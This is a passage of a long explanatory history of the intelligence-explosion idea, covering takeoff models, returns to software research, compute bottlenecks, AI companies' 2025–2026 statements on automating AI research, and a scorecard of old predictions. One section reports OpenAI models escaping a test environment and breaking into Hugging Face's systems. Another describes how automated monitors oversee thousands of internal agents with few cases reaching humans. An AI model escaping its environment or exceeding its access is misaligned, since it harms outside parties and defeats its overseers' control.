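Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind like a person's. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train one. Her lowest estimate, 10^24 operations, was based on a human life, in which a brain performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest, about 10^41, covered the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution. She made several estimates in between by using scaling laws to calculate how much training a network about as powerful as a brain would need. She then projected chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and budgets, and arrived at an even chance of economically transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she revised the date to about 2040.

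The lowest figure, to which Cotra had given little weight, has turned out to be too low. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and didn't transform the economy. Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021, arguing that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that one is a poor guide to the other. He also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, like the predictions that Charles Platt had complained about in Vinge's day.

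Cotra's projection left out the feedback in Good's argument, because AI in the projection does not speed up AI research. Davidson added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends would raise effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year.

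As effective compute rises in Davidson's model, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. This speeds up research on chips and software and raises output, which pays for more chips. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. He gave a 50% chance that takeoff would take less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one.

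Davidson measured what AI could do, whether or not anyone allowed it to. This avoids a problem with Christiano's test, which regulation could distort by keeping capable AI out of the economy. But Davidson guessed the two thresholds and the gap between them, and the length of takeoff depends heavily on that gap.

### A condition for an explosion

Later work concentrated on software, where the delays are shortest. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much developers can do with a given amount of compute, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of S is

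(dS/dt)/S = cR^a S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and b measures how quickly further gains get harder, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance. This is Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, with software in place of technology in general.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays the same, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers those chips can run. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a−b).

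If a = 1.2 and b = 1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.871 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, all the doublings together take 12/(1 − 0.871), or about 93 months. If a = 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and S never becomes infinite.

| a (with b = 1) | Months to 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinite S |
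|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46 | 70 | 87 | month 93 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 120 | 240 | never |
| 0.8 | 81 | 242 | 1,211 | never |

The ratio a/b is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Even in the last row, though, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under seven years, so the early part of an explosion could be hard to distinguish from a burst of progress that will fade.

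### How high is r?

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson, who had moved to Forethought, reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that r was probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then simulated what would follow in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They held compute constant and assumed that software had produced half of recent AI progress, so software would have to improve twice as fast just to maintain the overall pace. They still estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

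Later authors most often use the estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill thought the existing data were too weak to decide the question.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used these numbers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. Another author, Eric Horvitz, chaired the 2009 panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

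Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software's contribution to training efficiency, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace from replacing a few thousand researchers with a much larger automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce separately. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. It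 assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than current systems.

The value of a is questionable. If a is 1.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. Compute was also growing rapidly during the years covered, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high. With a corrected to 1 and r unchanged, progress would still become ten times as fast in about 23 months. But if the correction also brought r below 1, progress would not accelerate.

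### Ideas without computers

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If automated researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson states this objection using the formula that economists apply to automated tasks. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and K the compute for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. The pace of progress is

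(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit while the number of chips stays fixed, the first term shrinks to zero and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). That limit is 2 for ρ = −1, about 6 for ρ = −0.4 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. So an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers might make progress only a few times as fast. But a 32-fold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into less than two weeks, which most people would call an explosion.

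One reply is that compute for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If ρ were strongly negative, the shortage of researchers should have made extra chips almost useless by now, yet companies keep buying them. But the relevant input may be the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. Those models have grown about as fast as the supply of chips, so a company may not be able to run more of these experiments than before.

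Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both versions in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that researchers and compute could replace each other fairly easily when they used total compute, but hardly at all when they used the number of near-frontier experiments. The outcome therefore depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow, and better researchers might find ways to learn more from them.

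Another reply is that a company whose researchers thought ten times more slowly would surely make much slower progress, so speeding researchers up should help just as much. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison. But the effects needn't be symmetrical. A bakery with one oven would bake much less bread if it lost nine of its ten bakers, but it wouldn't bake ten times as much with a hundred.

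Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. If algorithmic efficiency then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until compute increases too.

More chips would relieve both shortages, so Forethought also studied the feedback loops that run through chip technology and chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the loops, and growth can accelerate if the total is above 1. For example, a software loop of 0.8 would die out on its own, but it could sustain acceleration alongside an economic loop of 0.3, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. Such an explosion would be slower than one driven by software alone, because factories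 and power stations take years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats this growth in physical production as a separate "industrial explosion".

### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how a software explosion might happen. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, which in March 2027 has AI that can do all the work of its best programmers. The company's algorithms are then improving about five times as fast as people could improve them without AI. This multiplier rises to 25 by August, 250 by November and 2,000 by December. Ten years of human research would take less than five months at a multiplier of 25 and about two weeks at 250.

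Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that whether the scenario is possible may depend on whether software can drive an explosion. Under the formula for compute bottlenecks, if compute stays at its starting level, a multiplier of 250 is possible only if ρ is above about −0.13, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if ρ is above about −0.09. The scenario therefore requires thinking to replace experiments almost as easily as when ρ is zero, where the formula sets no limit on the multiplier.

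*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one plausible course of events, and some of its authors expected the main milestones later. In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and most of their other predictions were on schedule. These results are some evidence about the trend leading up to automated research, but little about the explosion itself, which the scenario places in 2027.

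### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, tried to measure the feedback before full automation. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimated the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. The feedback can therefore sustain acceleration only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

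To see how close companies are to the threshold, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. To reach the threshold, that gain would have had to make research about twelve times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounding gain of 9% per point. On these figures, the loop is still too weak to accelerate progress without more people and chips.

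The authors think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first ones. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the coauthors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

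An acceleration might also stop early because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived "growth spurts", especially in work where a computer can quickly check whether a change has helped.

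Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for this, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The two papers also define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to become infinite in finite time, while Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of progress into months, so someone could reject the first kind of explosion and still expect the second.

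In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that growth can become infinite only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. The equation for S assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But if a new generation of AI takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, however good each one is. If the first doubles capability and the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256, capability rises nearly 33,000-fold in a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date.

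The same problem affects the 17-month calculation. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency would have to double in about 16 days, while large training runs can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the training. They say it is unclear how much either would help.

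### What remains of Good's argument

Good's central observation still holds. Designing machines is intellectual work, so machines that can do it may help build better ones. The newer models also correct his comparison between a machine and a single person by estimating how much AI adds to a whole company's research.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow no longer holds. Cunningham and colleagues quote it as an example of assuming that automated research is enough to guarantee an explosion, when ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. Chalmers had already noted that the argument needs an assumption about how much greater intelligence improves the ability to design. The condition that r must exceed 1 puts that assumption in a form researchers could measure if companies published how much they spend on people, experiments and automated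 research.

Good also assumed that the process would start with a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. In the newer models, it can start with AI that is good at AI research and mediocre at much else. The improvements might then stay mostly in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while progress in medicine or engineering still depends on slow experiments. An explosion could begin before anyone had built Good's ultraintelligent machine, and could also end without producing one.

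## When did AI developers make self-improving AI a stated goal?

Chan and colleagues asked in a September 2026 paper what would happen if AI took over AI research. By then, OpenAI had set a date for an automated AI researcher, Anthropic was publishing figures on how much of its research its Claude models did, and investors were funding start-ups that also aimed to automate AI research. Three years earlier, OpenAI had discussed AI systems that could do this mainly as a reason for caution.

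### From hazard to plan

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote about self-improving software in 2015, before he co-founded the company that December. A forum post, *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*, reprints the passages. Altman thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He suggested regulators could require human intervention before each new round of self-improvement, though he doubted the rules would prevent anything except accidents.

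OpenAI discussed self-improving AI in one paragraph of its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but didn't present it as a goal. The company wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, might be able to accelerate its own progress and cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

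That July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that works out how to make other AI systems follow human intentions. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and gave it four years. It reasoned that people can't reliably supervise systems much more intelligent than they are, and would need AI to help. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would first train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

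This was a safety project, but it was also a plan to automate a large part of AI research. Alignment researchers propose methods, write code, train models and interpret the results, and researchers trying to make AI more capable do much the same. An AI that could do alignment research could therefore probably do much of the work of improving AI capabilities. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, but kept the idea of automating research.

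OpenAI also listed automated research among the dangers in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In a passage quoted in the forum post, OpenAI warned that a model able to do AI research "fully autonomously" could "set off an intelligence explosion". A footnote defines the term much as Good did. But full autonomy may be a late warning sign, because in Davidson's model AI speeds up research well before it can do all of it.

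Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge*, which prompted the forum post, reports that Altman called self-improving AI "really scary" and said OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. The post's author suspected a misunderstanding, because automating AI research seemed to be part of OpenAI's plan. One commenter suggested that Altman's statement could be consistent with that plan. Altman might have meant a system that keeps changing itself without human involvement, while OpenAI was pursuing models that each help people build the next one. Later statements from the companies often depend on this difference.

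### Goals with dates

In June 2025, Altman claimed in *The Gentle Singularity* that the second kind of self-improvement had begun, with AI tools helping researchers find insights and build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said it wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. He also described slower loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres and robots eventually build more robots and chip factories. The only figure he gave for research was that some scientists said they were two or three times as productive as before.

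Mark Zuckerberg went a little further in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He gave no example or measurement, so readers couldn't tell whether he meant anything more than programmers using AI. His stated goal was a superintelligent assistant for everyone, and he presented self-improvement as a sign that this goal was getting closer.

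In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI made automated research a goal with deadlines, planning to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* put the automated researcher first among the company's three main goals. The accompanying forecast was vaguer. OpenAI said only that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a "significant fraction" of its research alongside its own staff, which could happen without any system that qualifies as a researcher.

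OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers didn't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Others founded companies to build self-improving AI. Axios reports that Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Lilian Weng left a start-up she had co-founded to lead work on self-improvement at OpenAI. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues announced that they were leaving to start Discovery Loop. They plan to build an automated research system and use it first to improve their own AI designs. Their plan is similar to that of UberTool, the imaginary company from the 2008 debate, but Discovery Loop will depend on Google for money and computing power, as Hanson would have expected.

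### What the companies say they have reached

Almost everything known about progress towards these goals comes from the companies' own measurements. The companies have the best data, but they also have a commercial interest in how it looks. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its account of self-improvement while preparing to sell shares to the public.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They write that Anthropic has not reached this point and that the outcome isn't inevitable. They report that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

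| Measure | Before | In spring 2026 | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much | almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% | 76% | a Claude model judged success |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times | 52 times | not a speed-up of real training runs |
| Suggests a better next step than a researcher took | 51% | 64% | only cases in which the researcher had taken a detour |

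The last row concerns what researchers call taste, the ability to choose what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. This test favours the models, since almost any alternative to a known mistake may look good. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

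Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Cunningham and colleagues would expect a growth spurt on problems like this one, which have a clear score.

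Favaro and Clark argue that progress could compound even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because most research consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. They also mention a limit to this, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the researchers can work at most 20 times as fast. They couldn't speed up further unless the choosing also got faster. Anthropic had already met a version of this problem, because engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

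On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its first R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

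Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A larger limitation is that the index shows who does the work, not how quickly the work advances. Anthropic could hand over a quarter of its tasks to Claude without coming near the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, because that threshold depends on how much more productive research becomes.

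Figures in the same publication show that human oversight of the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform depends mostly on other software. About 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review but passed only about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

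OpenAI said on 6 September that it had met its first deadline, for building a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every workday of its research staff, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Fewer staff were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

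The claim is easier to meet than it may sound, because "under human direction" allows a good deal of human help. Agents needed someone to step in at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning still made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that its supply of chips had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. The company concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research but gave no figure for the overall speed-up.

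### Has the singularity begun?

In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* rated the threat from a singularity as minimal, arguing that experts who couldn't say where AI would be in a month could hardly predict when a singularity would happen. By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity was close or had begun, though they meant different things by the term.

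Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most cautious. In May he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis called current AI agents a dress rehearsal. He thus treats the singularity as an event still to come, which fits an intelligence explosion better than accelerating change.

Altman said on a podcast released on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at lunch without being serious. His 2025 essay is a better guide to what he means. In it he wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit" along a smooth exponential curve, which matches the idea of the singularity as accelerating change. But he also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon",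 a phrase from the idea of the singularity as a point beyond which the future is unpredictable. The two ideas fit together badly, because an exponential curve looks the same from every point and has no horizon to cross. Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes also fits badly with an unpredictable future.

Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July and later wrote that AI was already superhuman at many things. His usage is closest to the definition of the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence. But Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and being superhuman at many things is still well short of superintelligence, which means surpassing people at nearly everything.

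Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most developed case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October. In the text, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quotes Vinge's 1993 essay and declares that "the singularity is here". His evidence is that AI had contributed to solving old mathematical problems, designed viruses and drug candidates, and begun to operate laboratory equipment. He expects all of science to speed up as a result. Although he takes his definition from Vinge, he predicts accelerating change. His examples show that AI can do research, but they don't show that each round makes the next one faster.

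Clark's economic figures are also modest for a singularity. According to Asianet Newsable, he described an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is about 9% growth a year, which is very fast for a rich country but less than half the 19% that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires.

The replies mostly assumed that "singularity" meant an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said he didn't believe the threshold had been reached, and he thought Altman didn't either, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both are right about Good's idea, but under Kurzweil's definition, sufficiently rapid progress is the singularity. The Week's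 *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a more basic complaint from the psychologist Gary Marcus, that none of the executives had defined what they meant.

Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a person crossing the horizon notices no change. If he is right, neither Altman nor his critics can tell from experience whether the crossing has happened. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning as they work. He likened them to a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day on the job. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) raises the same objection. Continual learning would help, but an intelligence explosion might not need it, because one model's discoveries can be used to train the next.

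Altman and Musk spoke shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barrat, who had traced Good's later doubts, agreed with Altman and cited the break-in as evidence that people had lost control. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The incident is serious evidence about control but little evidence about self-improvement, because an AI could escape without becoming more capable.

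People also point to how quickly new models appear. Shivam cites a count in which the gaps between Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. These gaps shrink much like Yudkowsky's doublings, and if they had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many models would have followed within about seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. Companies also decide what counts as a new model.

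### Calls to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking governments to prepare the means to slow AI development if automated research started to compound faster than institutions could keep up with. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", even if the companies agree that somebody eventually should.

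Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. Favaro and Clark thought verification would be harder than for an arms treaty, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and whoever secretly continued might take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic shares Vinge's worry about competition but proposes to work on verification, which he hadn't considered. Until verification is possible, Anthropic's promise doesn't oblige it to do anything.

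In September, leaders at both companies called for a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company announced its automated intern. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for regulation and industry support for a broader slowdown. Anthropic also planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its own staff's.

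Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* collects the responses, which differed widely. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules. Altman also wanted a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could manage it themselves. Zuckerberg thought companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. The day before his October lecture, however, Clark said on a panel in Bangkok that companies couldn't be the only ones making these decisions. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that his children's toys are more strictly regulated than the "literal superintelligence" he works on.

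OpenAI's report contains rare evidence of what happens when a developer restricts its own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added security rules for Astra, its most capable model. Over the next week, the computing power used for this type of training fell by 59% on Astra-class models but rose by 17% on other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed. Researchers had moved much of the freed capacity to models that the new rules didn't cover. A slowdown limited to the most capable models could therefore leave most of a company's research running, including research on automating research.

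## How well did the early predictions hold up?

Several of the predicted dates in this history have passed. The most recent was Friday, 13 November 2026, when the world's population would have become infinite according to a formula that von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960. The actual population was a little over eight billion. Here are the main predictions that name a year or a deadline, judged as of late November 2026.

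| Who | Prediction | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | infinite population in 2026 | failed | population growth slowed after 1968 |
| Good (1962, 1965) | ultraintelligent machine in 1978, or "more probable than not" by 2000 | failed | no machine in 2000 surpassed people at every intellectual activity |
| Solomonoff (1985) | runaway growth in AI research around 2036 | open | the date is ten years away |
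| Moravec (1988) | supercomputer with the brain's power by 2010 | held | Blue Gene/L passed his figure in 2005 |
| Moravec (1998) | machines with human intelligence by about 2040 | open | the date is ahead |
| Vinge (1993) | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | open | it didn't come before 2005, and 2030 is ahead |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | brain-scale hardware in 2021, infinite speed in 2025 | failed | computers didn't take over their own design |
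| Yudkowsky (1998) | superhuman AI within five years, given brain-scale computers and a Manhattan Project | undecidable | nobody gave him the project |
| Yudkowsky (1999) | seed AI by 2010 at the latest | failed | nobody built one |
| Bostrom (1998) | superintelligence by 2033, less than 50% likely | open | either outcome would fit his odds |
| Kurzweil (1999, 2005) | AI that passes as human by 2029 | open | the standard has changed since |
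| Kurzweil (2005) | human intelligence a billion times greater by 2045 | undecidable | nobody has a unit for it |

The early forecasts were more accurate about hardware than about machine intelligence. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost $1,599 in 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second. That is close to the 10^14 that Moravec expected for $1,000 in the 2020s, but only about a hundredth of what Kurzweil's price formula gives for the same year and sum. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast failed because he treated enough raw computing power as equivalent to a machine that could do design work. Hanson raised roughly this objection at the time.

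Good's failure is milder than it looks, because he called the outcome only "more probable than not," which allows for a nearly 50% chance of being wrong. Yudkowsky made his predictions with more confidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record, reports the impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident" belief about technology guided his work at each stage of his career.

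### Insight, compute and code

Predictions about how AI would advance are better evidence of who understood it than predicted dates, which can be right by luck. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the published debate, including its additions up to 2013, and scored the claims that later events could test.

One of the clearest disagreements was over how much AI progress depended on computing power. Yudkowsky thought AI needed about ten more deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, to reach the human level. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods "more vigorously".

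Events supported Hanson's view. The rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Neural networks were already decades old, but AlexNet's developers ran theirs on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger one in a week. 1a3orn notes that the compute used for training doubled about every six months from then until 2020.

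Some replies to 1a3orn defend Yudkowsky. One argues that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on the computers they had if somebody had sent them the important papers of the 2010s. Algorithms have certainly mattered, though on the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, compute accounts for a little under 60% of the combined progress, measured in doublings. But Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim. He thought a small team with the right ideas could do without large amounts of compute, and nobody has come close to doing that.

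Another reply is that a laptop can run a language model, so thinking may take little computation even though finding the right network takes a lot. This supports Yudkowsky a little, but the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were far weaker than the best ones, and a laptop couldn't have trained them.

Good had come closer in 1965 with his vast neural network, whose size could make up for a lack of ingenuity.

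Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to improve itself by reading and rewriting its own code, but no such system has led the field. Developers improve today's systems largely by training successors. He was right that AI would help to improve AI, since it now writes much of the code for that work.

### One method or many pieces of content?

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense facts. Hanson found it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English name in the system with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well after such a change, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the world. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Cyc now holds about 25 million statements, and the leading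 AI systems don't need them.

Hanson also thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than AI to arrive first, but AI is now far ahead. 1a3orn gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men were very unsure about dates.

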